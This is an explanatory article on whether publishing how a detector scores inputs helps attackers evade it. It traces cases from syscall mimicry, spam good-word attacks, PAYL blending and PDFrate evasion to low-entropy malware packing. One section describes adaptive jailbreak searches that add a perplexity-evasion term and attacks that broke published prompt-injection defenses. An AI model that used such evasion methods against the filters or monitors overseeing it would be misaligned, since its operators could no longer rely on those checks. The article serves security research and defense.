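# Does publishing how a defense detects attacks lead to attacks that evade it?

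## What a detection statistic is and what it means to publish one

Operators of email services, company networks and chatbots receive mostly harmless inputs and a small share of attacks, and nobody can read everything. They use detectors, which are programs that compute a number from each input, called a detection statistic, and raise an alarm when it passes a cutoff. The people who design detectors often publish how they compute this number, in a research paper, in open-source code or in a product's documentation. Colleagues can then check the work, but attackers can also read it and try to design attacks whose number doesn't pass the cutoff. People in security have long disagreed about whether defenders should therefore keep their methods secret. The dispute has revived with language models, the programs behind chatbots, because many of their defenses consist of a detection statistic and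 a cutoff.

### From an input to a decision

A detection statistic is a number that a defense computes from an input, or from a model's reaction to the input, to decide whether the input is an attack. The threshold is the value beyond which the defense flags the input. Users may see only the verdict, but it is usually based on such a number. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) notes that classifiers typically assign labels by applying a threshold to a continuous score.

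In this example with invented numbers, a detector gives every input a whole-number score from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the input is more suspicious. It scores one day's 10,000 harmless inputs and 100 attacks as follows.

| Score | Harmless inputs | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 59 | 9,500 | 5 |
| 60 to 79 | 450 | 25 |
| 80 to 100 | 50 | 70 |

If the operator flags everything from 80 up, the detector catches 70 attacks, misses 30 and raises 50 false alarms. Its detection rate, the share of attacks that it flags, is 70%, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it flags, is 0.5%. If the operator flags everything from 60 up, the detector misses only 5 attacks but raises 500 false alarms. Although the false positive rate is only 5%, someone now has to deal with 595 alarms a day, 84% of them false.

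That imbalance arises because attacks are rare. In a starker example from the University of Texas lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*, 1% of traffic is hostile and the detector is right 90% of the time on both hostile and harmless traffic, so about 92% of its alarms are false. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* found that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance. Defenders therefore have little room to lower a threshold, which benefits attackers whether or not they know it.

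An attacker can evade detection by reworking an attack to lower its score, for example from 85 to 75 when the threshold is 80. The operator can respond by lowering the threshold to 60, but this adds 450 false alarms a day. Because defenders can respond this way, Biggio and colleagues modeled an attacker who pushes the score as low as possible rather than stopping just below the threshold. For such an attacker, the exact threshold is probably the least useful thing a defender could publish, and the statistic itself matters far more.

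### Entropy, perplexity and embeddings

Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a set of symbols is. If symbol i makes up a share p(i) of the set, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i)

A file in which every byte has the same value has an entropy of 0. If two values each make up half the file, the entropy is 1 bit. A byte can take 256 values, and the entropy reaches its maximum of log₂ 256, or 8 bits, when all of them occur equally often. The same formula works on a model's predictions. If a classifier puts all its probability on one answer, the prediction has an entropy of 0, and if it splits the probability evenly between four answers, the entropy is 2 bits.

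Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, offer the opening "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which *blue* or *clear* is likely and *refrigerator* is not. For a text of N words, perplexity is the Nth root of the inverse of the probability that the model gives to the whole text:

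PP = P(w₁ … w_N)^(−1/N)

If a text has four words, each with a probability of 1 in 10, the whole text has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Its perplexity is the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10. *N-Grams and Language Models* (Singh, 2024) describes perplexity as a weighted average branching factor, which here means that the four words are as hard to predict as four choices among ten equally likely words. If the last word instead had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the perplexity would rise to 100.

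An embedding is the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent an input internally. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose known harmless inputs cluster around (1, 2). A new input at (1.3, 2.4) is 0.5 away from the center, while another at (4, 6) is 5 away, and a detector can use that distance as its statistic. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) describes a different design, which finds the training examples whose embeddings are closest to the new input's and checks their labels. The labels help estimate how uncertain the prediction is, and a system can refuse inputs when that uncertainty is too high.

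### How an attack takes the statistic into account

An adaptive attack is one designed with a particular defense in mind. In its general form, the attacker gives each candidate input two scores. One measures how close the candidate comes to the attacker's goal, and the other, the evasion term, measures how normal it looks by the detector's statistic. A weight sets how much the evasion term counts, and a search procedure repeatedly changes the candidate to improve the combined total. With no weight on the evasion term, this is an ordinary attack that ignores the detector, while with all the weight on it, the search makes the input look normal without pursuing the attacker's goal.

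Between those extremes the two scores can conflict, because the changes that make an attack work may be the ones the detector measures. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested this on jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Automated searches for jailbreaks at the time tended to produce gibberish, which has high perplexity, and a simple perplexity filter stopped nearly all of these prompts on five open models. The researchers then added an evasion term for perplexity to the search. As they raised its weight, the attack soon did worse than the same harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. At the highest weight they tried before the attack became useless, only 20% of the attacks passed a stricter version of the filter, which checks the text in short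 stretches.

Jain and colleagues called this a stark departure from work on images, where an attacker can change every pixel by tiny amounts and would normally satisfy both scores. Text has to be changed a whole token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, which makes the search clumsy and slow. The conflict they measured was therefore partly due to the search methods of 2023, and they said that better methods might remove it. They had also set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so none of those requests could trigger the filter. The filter detected odd text, which the attacks of that time happened to produce, but it can miss harmful requests written fluently. It also flagged 6 to 9% of ordinary prompts on average, which would mean 600 to 900 false alarms in the invented day above.

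### What there is to disclose

"Publishing a defense" can mean many things. A perplexity filter in front of a chatbot shows the range.

| What becomes known | In the case of the perplexity filter |
|---|---|
| That a defense exists | The company announces that it screens prompts |
| The method | It looks for text that a language model finds hard to predict |
| The features | It measures the whole prompt and also short stretches of it |
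| The training data | The texts behind the scoring model, and the prompts that engineers used to choose the threshold |
| The parameters | The scoring model itself, as a file that anyone can run |
| The threshold | The perplexity at which the filter flags a prompt |
| Live scores | The perplexity of each prompt, which the service returns to the sender |
| The secret key | In a keyed variant, a random value that picks, say, which of several models scores a prompt |

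The list extends one by Biggio and colleagues, who separate five things an attacker may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the learned parameters, and feedback from the running system. A company can disclose some items on the list without disclosing others. For example, it can hide its method and still return live scores, or publish everything except the threshold.

Researchers group these degrees under three labels. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with minimal knowledge or none, who may still be able to send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box covers everything in between. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) further distinguish black-box attackers who see the model's probabilities from those who see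 only its final answer. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that even an attacker with "zero knowledge" knows something. For example, anyone who attacks a malware scanner knows that it scans for malware, can guess what sort of files its makers trained it on, and needs some idea of which changes to a file could affect the verdict.

Papernot gives two reasons why a secret model rarely stays secret in practice. First, an insider can leak it, or someone can reverse-engineer a device that contains it. Second, an attacker who can only send queries can use the answers to train a substitute, then look for attacks on the substitute, many of which also work on the original. Disclosure most reliably reduces the work involved. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) mentions an earlier analysis of published defenses in which rebuilding the defenses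 took five times as long as testing them. Released code would have avoided most of that rebuilding, and it would save an attacker the same work.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and open design

The classic position on what to keep secret comes from military telegraphy. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a cipher. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) translates the second as requiring that the system not depend on secrecy and that it "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". The third is that the keys must be easy to change. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Relying instead on the secrecy of the design is called security through obscurity.

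In 1975 two computer scientists at MIT, Saltzer and Schroeder, applied the idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* as the principle of open design. They wrote, "The design should not be secret," in a page of principles that Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduced for a university security course. They argued that many reviewers can examine an open mechanism without weakening it, that skeptical users can check for themselves that it is good enough, and that secrecy is unrealistic for anything that people distribute widely. In a footnote they noted that people used to military security disagreed. These people accepted that a mechanism should not depend on ignorance, but they wanted to hide the design anyway because that makes breaking in harder and especially raises the intruder's risk of getting caught.

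Neither principle requires anyone to publish. Kerckhoffs asked designers to plan as if the enemy had the machine, and machine learning researchers adopted this assumption as a rule for testing. Carlini and colleagues tell designers to assume an attacker with complete knowledge of the defense, because a defense that survives such an attacker also survives a less informed one, but not vice versa. Jain and colleagues considered this assumption too strict for many situations. They preferred to test chatbot defenses against attackers who cannot see the detector or the model's parameters, as was the case with ChatGPT.

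Unlike a cipher, an ordinary detection statistic has no key, and this causes much of the trouble with published detectors. A cipher can be public because all its secrecy is in the key, but publishing a detection statistic in full leaves nothing secret. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to hold back a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. The threshold meets only the first condition. An operator can change it in a moment, but queries leak information about it, because each flagged or accepted input shows which side of the threshold it fell on. A keyed detector, whose method is public but whose behavior depends on a secret value, is meant to supply the missing key.

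### Three claims in one question

The question whether publishing a detection method leads to attacks that evade it runs together three claims, which need different evidence:

1. Researchers will publish an evasion.
2. Real attackers will use one.
3. The publication was the cause.

The easiest claim to support is that researchers will publish an evasion. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads, meant to redirect it from its user's task). Their attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve their goal) was above 90% for most of the defenses, while the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Only some of the defenses were detectors. The team also deliberately used ample computing power, because it wanted to know whether a defense could fail, however much computing that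 took.

Whether real attackers follow depends on cost and motive. Carlini and colleagues remark that real adversaries may gain little money from the much-studied attack on how self-driving cars read road signs. Jain and colleagues budgeted 513,000 model evaluations for the attack, a serious expense for most people who want a chatbot to misbehave. But people who write prompts by hand need no such budget, and in a contest run by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 human participants beat every defense put before them.

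Causation is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires guessing what would have happened without the paper. Biggio and Roli recount that spammers misspelled telltale words, padded their messages with innocent words guessed at random, and from 2005 hid their text in images. A spammer can learn much of this by sending mail and seeing what arrives. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, argue more generally that the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, which exists whether or not anyone describes an attack on it. That is true, but it doesn't settle how soon attackers find the flaw or how much effort they need to find it, and Hall and colleagues grant that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder. The paper cannot have caused an evasion that attackers used before it was published. A later evasion is weak evidence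 that the paper caused it, unless the attackers relied on a detail that they could have got only from the paper.

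## 1996 to 2014: intrusion detectors, spam filters and PDF scanners

In some early cases from intrusion detection, the monitoring of computers and networks for break-ins, one group published a detection statistic in detail and another group later published a way around it. This took six years in one case and about two in another. Spammers, by contrast, were already evading filters when researchers began to measure how well the evasion worked.

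### System calls and mimicry attacks

A program must ask the operating system to open a file, send data over a network or start another program, and each such request is called a system call. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) proposed detecting break-ins from the order of these calls. They reasoned that a program repeats the same short sequences of calls because its code stays the same, and that an intruder who takes it over will probably produce different sequences.

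Their detector first records the program in normal use. It slides a short window along the record and notes which calls follow which, and at what distance. It then does the same with new activity and counts the pairs that are missing from its notes. The detection statistic is the number of mismatches as a percentage of the maximum possible. For a record of L calls and a window that looks k calls ahead, that maximum is

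k · (L − (k + 1)/2)

In the paper's example, the record has eight calls and the window extends three calls ahead, so there can be at most 18 mismatches. Changing a single call produces four, or 22% of the maximum.

Forrest and colleagues tried this on sendmail, a widely used Unix mail program. They sent 112 test messages that covered as many normal uses as they could think of. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct entries in the database, so the program's behavior was very regular. With a window of six calls, other common programs had mismatch rates of about 5 to 32% against sendmail's database, while successful break-ins through sendmail had rates of 0.3 to 4.2%. The team did not set a threshold for the mismatch rate, and a harmless fault, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other in a loop, had a rate of 1.8%, higher than some of the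 break-ins.

Forrest and colleagues listed attacks that the method would probably miss, such as an intruder who logs in with someone else's password. The list did not include an intruder who deliberately imitates the program's normal behavior. They hoped that each site would have its own database, so that a break-in that worked at one site might fail or raise an alarm at another.

In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) studied how an intruder can evade a detector by imitating normal behavior, which they called a mimicry attack. They compared the call sequences that the detector accepts as normal with those that achieve the attacker's aim. If any sequence belongs to both sets, the attacker can use it without raising an alarm, and a computer can search for such a sequence quickly. Wagner had sketched the idea with another colleague in 2001, and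 a separate team reached similar results by another method in 2002.

Wagner and Soto tested their attack on pH, which Somayaji and Forrest had built as a successor to the 1996 detector. They trained pH for two days on a file-transfer server and picked an existing attack script more or less at random. pH detected the script. Their first search for an undetectable version failed because the script needed three system calls that the server never made in normal use. They then changed the script's goal from opening an interactive session to adding a hidden administrator account, which needed none of the three. After they padded the sequence with calls that have no effect, it produced zero mismatches, so pH would have missed it at any threshold. Once they had written the software, the work took a few hours.

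They acknowledged that they had never built the new sequence into a working attack or run it against a machine that pH protected. They had checked it with a stricter detector related to pH, and had tested only one script on one server program. They wrote that it was unclear how serious a threat mimicry would be in practice.

Wagner and Soto chose pH because it was the only such detector whose source code they could get. They wanted to examine several others but couldn't, so the published break of pH doesn't show whether the closed detectors were any better. Wagner and Soto thought secrecy would not have lasted anyway, since the source code of a popular detector leaks sooner or later. They also expected, but did not test, that an attacker could reconstruct most of a site's database from similar machines. If true, this would undermine the hope that each site's database would differ enough to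 protect it. They recommended that designers release full implementations so that others could analyze them.

They offered no example of a criminal using mimicry against a detector like pH. But the attack script they had picked, which shared its payload with many others, tried by default to escape from a "chroot jail", a common and rather weak way of confining a program to one part of the file system. They took this to mean that once a weak protection is widespread enough, attackers build the countermeasure into everything. If so, real attackers respond to how many machines use a defense, and a paper about a detector that hardly anyone runs may not lead to evasion attacks outside universities.

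### Good words in spam

Spam filters were used far more widely. Researchers had described filters based on word statistics by 1998, and these became popular in the early 2000s. Such a filter learns from past mail how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages, and combines the evidence from the words in a new message into one score. A drug name raises the score, and a word typical of office correspondence lowers it. The obvious way to evade such a filter is to add words that lower the score, which researchers call a good word attack.

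Spammers were using good word attacks before researchers studied them. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) described the attack as already "one of the most common techniques" for getting past a filter. Spammers needed to know that filters counted words, which was public knowledge, but anyone who knew that could think of the attack, and no particular paper gave them the idea.

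*On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) reviews what spammers had tried against statistical filters and concludes that none of it had yet worked strongly. One reason was that filters varied, so a trick that fooled one often failed on another. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports that Lowd and Meek found that adding random or merely common words was ineffective against a naive Bayes filter, the standard type, which treats each word as separate evidence. An attacker had to find words much more typical of legitimate mail than of spam.

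Lowd and Meek measured how much feedback from a filter helps spammers get past it by adding good words. In a passive attack, the spammer gets no feedback and has to guess which words are good. Adding 150 or fewer well-chosen words got half of the previously blocked spam past either of the two filters they tested. In an active attack, the spammer can send test messages and see which ones arrive, and 30 words were enough for the same result. The spammer needed fewer words despite learning nothing new about the filter's design. In a related paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that attackers know a classifier perfectly. They gave efficient methods for learning enough from its outputs to evade it, at least when the classifier simply adds up a weight for each feature.

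One evasion from this period depended on how a particular filter counted words. Most filters of the time, such as SpamBayes and DSPAM, registered only whether a word appeared in a message, but POPFile, an open-source filter, also counted repetitions. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) demonstrates that exploiting this difference was enough to get spam delivered. Somebody who knew only that POPFile was a statistical filter would have had no reason to try this attack. However, the demonstration is a trade press article, not evidence that spammers used the attack.

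Some filter designers looked for information that a spammer could not have. One proposal, according to Virus Bulletin, was to treat common words as neutral and to trust a word only if an attacker would struggle to guess whether the recipient used it. The filter could then be public while each user's vocabulary stayed secret. The designers of the next network detector relied on much the same idea.

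### PAYL and blending attacks

In 2004 Wang and Stolfo, two computer scientists at Columbia University, published PAYL in *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection*. PAYL inspects the payload of network packets, meaning the content as opposed to the addressing. It learns how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in normal traffic to a given service, with separate profiles for packets of different lengths. For a new packet it computes the distance

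d = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ| / (σᵢ + α)

Here xᵢ is the share of byte value i in the new packet, yᵢ is its average share in normal traffic, σᵢ is how much that share usually varies (its standard deviation), and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the letter e normally makes up 10% of a packet, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If e makes up 14% of a new packet, it adds about 2 to the distance. With a threshold of 256, PAYL allows the shares of the 256 byte values to differ from normal by an average of about one standard deviation.

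This simple statistic worked better than its designers expected. On a public test set from 1999, PAYL detected 57 of the 97 attacks visible to it, with a false positive rate below 1% on each service. In one case, it detected nearly 100% of the attacks in web traffic, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. When Wang and Stolfo ran it on traffic to their own department's web server, it detected packets from Code Red II, a real worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself).

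Wang and Stolfo knew about mimicry and designed PAYL to resist it. They argued that even though the method was public, it would resist mimicry because attackers "would not know the distribution of the normal flow to their intended victim". To mimic that traffic, an attacker would have to record it for a long time, analyze it as PAYL does, and then work out how to pad an attack to match.

Two years later, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues challenged that assumption in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006). Polymorphic attacks change their appearance each time, so scanners that look for fixed patterns miss them. PAYL could still catch them because they don't look like normal traffic. A blending attack also adjusts its bytes to match the normal profile. In the paper's scenario, the attacker already controls a machine that regularly exchanges data with the victim. The attacker records some of this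 traffic and runs PAYL's own learning procedure on it to get a profile close to the victim's. More traffic gives a better profile, but in theory a single normal packet could serve as a model.

The attacker in this scenario does not know the threshold, but Fogla and colleagues assumed that an attacker could estimate it from the rate of false alarms that operators generally tolerate. Finding the best possible disguise can be computationally very hard, but an approximate one was enough. They tested a real attack and reported that blending let it evade both the original PAYL and a version that counts pairs of bytes. In *Advanced Polymorphic Worms*, an earlier study by Fogla's co-author Kolesnikov, neither PAYL nor two other anomaly detectors reliably detected a worm that imitated normal traffic.

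Of the cases so far, this one depended most clearly on disclosure, since the attacker's central step is to run the published algorithm. But Fogla and colleagues mention an earlier toolkit, CLET, that was publicly available to novices and already padded attacks to bring their byte frequencies closer to normal. They judged its imitation too crude to be safe from detectors like PAYL. Toolmakers had therefore anticipated this kind of statistic, and PAYL's publication let researchers match it closely. Real attackers later used blending to get past detectors, but it is hard to say whether they learned it from the research or from tools like CLET. Besides matching byte frequencies, the attacker needs a foothold on a machine that the victim already communicates with, and has to find out which detector the victim uses.

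### Anagram, KIDS and the idea of a secret key

PAYL relied on a secret that its designers didn't control. Their next detector, Anagram (2006), measures the share of short runs of bytes in a packet that didn't appear in the normal traffic it was trained on. Using runs rather than single bytes already makes normal traffic harder to imitate. The randomized version also adds a secret that the designers did control, a mask that determines which parts of a packet the detector evaluates together. An attacker who knows the whole method, and even the site's normal traffic, might still not know how to arrange the bytes.

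The mask makes this version a keyed detector. KIDS, short for Keyed Intrusion Detection System, extended the idea around 2010. It splits packet contents into "words" and learns which ones are normal. Its key is the secret set of characters that separate the words. Detectors at two sites with the same traffic but different keys would learn different models, and the designers expected this to stop mimicry.

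Researchers found ways to recover both keys. *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) shows that an attacker who can send chosen inputs to Anagram for a short time can recover the mask. The paper calls the randomization "a double-edged sword" because Anagram is easier to attack when the attacker knows the mask than when there is no randomization. It also proposes a simple countermeasure. In *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (2015), Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues found that recovering the key was extremely simple for an attacker who could send probes and get feedback, and took only a small number of queries in both settings they examined. They concluded that KIDS did not have the security its designers had claimed.

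Both attacks require the attacker to see how the detector responds. An intrusion detector that blocks suspicious packets reveals its verdict on every probe, but if it only alerts an administrator, the sender learns nothing and neither attack can start. Good ciphers are designed so that an attacker can see many outputs without learning the key, but the verdicts of these two detectors revealed information about their keys. Changing the key often would limit the damage, but KIDS has to relearn its model for each new key. Researchers carried out these attacks, and there are no reports of criminals doing the same. Designers later revived the idea of using a secret key in a detector for image classifiers and for checks against prompt injection.

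### PDFrate and the value of each disclosure

All of these studies gave the attacker a fixed amount of knowledge, but *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) varied it. Its target was PDFrate, a free online service that estimated how likely a PDF file was to be malicious. PDFrate's designers, Smutz and Stavrou, had published its method in 2012, and another team reported the first evasion, on a small scale, in 2013.

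PDFrate computes 202 features of a file, such as its size, the number of fonts and the length of the author's name. It feeds them to a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each of which votes on the file. The score is the share of trees that vote "malicious", and the service showed it to anyone who uploaded a file. Smutz and Stavrou had described 135 of the features in a technical report. One of the service's three classifiers was trained on 10,000 files from a public collection, and a list of those files was also online. As with pH, researchers tested the most open version: Šrndić and Laskov attacked this classifier and left out the other two because their training data were unavailable.

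The team rebuilt the 135 documented features, which they described as slow, expert work but only a small hurdle for a motivated attacker. They could change 68 of them, about a third of all the features PDFrate used, without affecting how the PDF worked. They tested 100 malicious files that PDFrate had already seen in training, which should have made evasion harder. All but three started with a score of 100%. The team prepared every attack on its own computers against a stand-in for PDFrate, uploaded only the finished files, and used a separate analysis service to check that they were still malicious.

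The simpler of the two attacks, mimicry, copied the features of a harmless file as far as possible. The team did this with 30 harmless files and kept the version that scored best on the stand-in. The other attack changed the features step by step, guided by the stand-in's score and an added term that kept the result close to real harmless files. It doesn't work on a random forest, so the team could use it only when the stand-in was a different type of classifier. The table gives PDFrate's median score for the modified files, using the better attack at each level of knowledge.

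| What the attacker knew | The stand-in | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (original files) | None | About 100% |
| Features | Different classifier, files the attacker collected | About 33% |
| Features and classifier | Same type of classifier, files the attacker collected | 37% |
| Features and training data | Different classifier, PDFrate's training files | 29% |
| Features, training data and classifier | Close copy of PDFrate | 28% |

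The 37% looks out of order because only mimicry was possible when the attacker knew the features and the classifier but not the training data. For mimicry alone, the median score was 42% when the attacker knew only the features, 37% when the attacker also knew the classifier, and 28% with the training data as well. If an operator had flagged files scoring above 50%, at least three quarters of the modified files would have passed in every attack except mimicry with knowledge of only the features.

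So an attacker who knew only the features could achieve nearly all of the drop. Training data was the next most useful thing to know, and its main benefit may have been certainty. Without it, an attacker with the right type of classifier saw a median score of about 18% on the stand-in, when the real score was 37%. With it, the score was 29% on the stand-in and 28% on PDFrate. Such an attacker can tell how well an attack will do without risking exposure by probing the live system.

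The fall from 100% to 33% doesn't show how much publishing the features helped attackers, because the 100% is for files that nobody had modified. Šrndić and Laskov did not test an attacker who tries to evade PDFrate without knowing its features, and said they knew of no technique for doing so at the time. Some of the drop also reflects a design weakness. For speed, PDFrate searched a file's raw bytes instead of reading the file as a PDF viewer would, so it counted added material that viewers ignore. The researchers said they had picked PDFrate partly because it was well documented and its features were easy to manipulate, unlike those of more prominent malware detectors. They reported no criminals evading PDFrate, but criminals probably had little reason to evade a research service.

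PDFrate's designers expected attackers to disguise malicious files by giving the six most informative features random values typical of harmless files. They found that they could counter this by including such disguised files in the training data. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that the countermeasure worked against that attack, but it had almost no effect against their own mimicry attack, and detection accuracy fell below 10%. When they added examples of their attack to the training data, the classifier resisted it. The defense works well if the defender guesses the attack correctly, but Šrndić and Laskov considered it unrealistic to count on that.

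Šrndić and Laskov suggested that designers use features that reflect what makes a file dangerous rather than its side effects, or classifiers that spread their reliance over many features. For detectors built on hand-picked features that are easy to compute, the only protection they saw was to hide a critical mass of knowledge about the features. It is unclear how much that would be, but Smutz and Stavrou had left 67 of PDFrate's 202 features undocumented, and the attacks succeeded without them.

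## 2007 to 2025: byte entropy as a sign of packed malware

Criminals had more reason to evade entropy checks on program files than to evade a research service like PDFrate, because many of the tools that analysts use on Windows malware include these checks. Malware authors were evading them by 2012 at the latest, and a large 2020 study measured how common this had become.

### Why packing raises entropy

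Packing means storing a program in compressed or encrypted form, together with a short routine that restores the original code in memory when the program runs. Software companies pack programs to save space or to hinder copying. Malware authors do it because a scanner that reads the file without running it finds only the routine and scrambled bytes. An analyst has to unpack the file to see the original code, often by running it in an isolated environment, which takes far longer than reading it. Many analysis systems therefore start with a quick test for packing and unpack only the files it flags.

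Byte entropy can serve as that test. Ordinary program code uses some byte values much more than others. Compression removes this pattern and encryption hides it, so both make the 256 possible values about equally common, which pushes entropy toward its maximum of 8 bits. *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2020) measured the code of 1,000 ordinary Windows programs and found an average entropy of about 6.2 bits. Common tools classify a file as packed if its entropy is 7.0 bits or higher.

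High entropy suggests that a file is packed but doesn't show that it is malicious. In *ViPER*, Qaiser, Tahir and colleagues (2026) ran Detect It Easy, a free tool that identifies packers, on 200,000 Windows programs, and it labeled 76% of the malware and 73% of the harmless programs as packed. Analysts mostly use the entropy check to choose which files to examine more closely, so malware that evades it may escape that examination.

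### From the first paper to Zeus

According to Mantovani and colleagues, Robert Lyda and James Hamrock were the first to use entropy to identify packed malware, in 2007. Their tool divided a file into blocks of 256 bytes and computed the entropy of each block. It labeled the file as packed or encrypted if the average exceeded 6.677 bits and the highest block exceeded 7.199. Lyda and Hamrock derived both thresholds from 100 Windows programs that they had packed with three different packers, and they published the numbers. (Short blocks score lower than whole files, since even 256 random bytes almost never include every value once.)

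In the same paper that introduced the statistic, they also warned that malware authors could defeat it by padding encrypted data with redundant bytes to make it look less random. The idea of measuring entropy spread quickly. In 2008, Ebringer and Sun were already complaining in *Packer visualisation* that most of the algorithms they had seen gave only one value for the whole file.

In January 2012, Ugarte-Pedrero, Santos and colleagues published *Countering Entropy Measure Attacks on Packed Software Detection*, which described countermeasures against entropy-based detection in real samples of Zeus, then one of the most widespread malware families. Zeus's developers used custom packers and, according to Mantovani and colleagues, padded the encrypted data with repeated bytes, a trick that Lyda and Hamrock had predicted five years earlier. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues proposed an entropy measure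 that resisted this trick, but Mantovani and colleagues judged that it was tailored to Zeus and would fail against other common techniques.

Baig, Zavarsky and colleagues (2012) made a theoretical argument in *The study of evasion of packed PE from static detection* that the signs scanners use to recognize packed files are incidental, and that malware authors can change them more or less easily. Mantovani and colleagues date this paper to 2010, before the Zeus report, but the conference took place in June 2012, five months after the report. Baig and colleagues therefore can't have given the Zeus authors the idea.

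### The 2020 measurement

Until 2020 most researchers treated low-entropy packing as a curiosity. To find out how common it was, Mantovani and colleagues randomly selected 50,000 Windows programs submitted to VirusTotal, an online scanning service, between 2013 and 2019. They accepted a file only if more than 20 antivirus engines flagged it as malicious and its entropy was below 7.0, both overall and in each section. The usual entropy rule would have labeled all of these files as unpacked.

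To find out which programs were packed, the team ran each one in a virtual machine for up to 40 minutes, with a simulated internet connection, and logged everything the program wrote to memory. If the program later executed what it had written, it had unpacked some code. The team ignored very small pieces of code and discarded 3,705 programs that had done too little to judge, which left 46,295.

| Result | Files | Share |
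|---|---|---|
| Packed with a low-entropy scheme | 14,583 | 31.5% |
| Packed, with high-entropy data where common checks don't look | 5,386 | 11.6% |
| Not packed | 26,326 | 56.9% |

Among the low-entropy schemes, substitution accounted for 85% of the files, padding and encoding together for 12%, and transposition for 0.3%. The team could not classify the other 2%.

A second sample came from advanced persistent threats, the industry's name for skilled and patient intruders who often work for states. It contained 476 low-entropy files from 2015 to 2018, and 15% of them were packed. This is about half the rate in the main sample, so low-entropy packing was not a specialty of these groups. But one of the most thorough examples came from GreyEnergy, an espionage group that attacked energy companies in Ukraine and Poland. In one of its programs, the packed code contained the same bytes as the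 original in a different order, so both had the same entropy and no entropy threshold could have separated them.

Mantovani and colleagues then tested whether other published signs of packing could identify packed files with low entropy. They combined the features from 15 earlier approaches, all computable without running the file, and trained three types of classifier on some of the low-entropy files. A neural network had the best detection rate, missing 12% of the packed files and flagging 7% of the unpacked ones. A random forest flagged only 0.2% of the unpacked files but missed 27 to 33% of the packed ones. The paper's conclusion gives 70% as the best detection rate, which fits the random forest but not the neural network. Either way, the classifiers did much worse than earlier studies had reported for packed files in general, even though their training data included examples of the evasion.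 Leaving out the entropy features changed the error rates by at most about two percentage points.

The 31.5% is a share of malware that the team had selected for low entropy, so the share among all malware must be smaller, though nobody has measured it. If a fifth of all malware had low entropy throughout, for example, low-entropy packing would account for about 6% of the total. The study also counted files rather than authors, and three malware families supplied 49% of the files with low-entropy packing. Two families supplied nearly all of the files with hidden high-entropy data.

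But the 2020 study probably missed some packed files. Li, Ming and colleagues (2025) reexamined the files it had labeled as unpacked and reported, in *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection*, that 1,484 of them contained packed data that they unpacked when run. Adding these would raise the share of packed files from 31.5% to about 35%.

### Whether publication caused the evasion

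Some malware authors clearly had entropy checks in mind. Padding hides nothing by itself and makes the file larger, so its most likely purpose is to lower the entropy. One sample in the 2020 study contained encrypted code with an entropy of 7.63 bits, wrapped in a second layer that lowered it to 6.57. That layer has no obvious purpose except to get past an entropy check.

For most of the files, the motive is less clear. Substitution leaves entropy unchanged or raises it slightly, but it is also one of the simplest ways to hide code, so an author who had never heard of entropy checks might choose it. Padding and encoding, which lower entropy, appeared in about 1,800 files, or 4% of those the team analyzed. The 4% is probably a better guide to deliberate evasion than the 31.5%, though it leaves out authors who chose a weak substitution to evade entropy checks.

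Timing doesn't settle the question either. Without comparable figures from before and after 2007, nobody can say how much changed when the method became public. Lyda and Hamrock found that the entropy of packed sections in malware rose from 2000 to 2005 for nearly every type of section, as one would expect if malware authors had no reason yet to keep it low. But they averaged only sections that already exceeded their threshold, so they would have missed any low-entropy packing. Mantovani and colleagues describe low-entropy packing as increasing, but they pool their results for 2013 to 2019 rather than reporting them by year.

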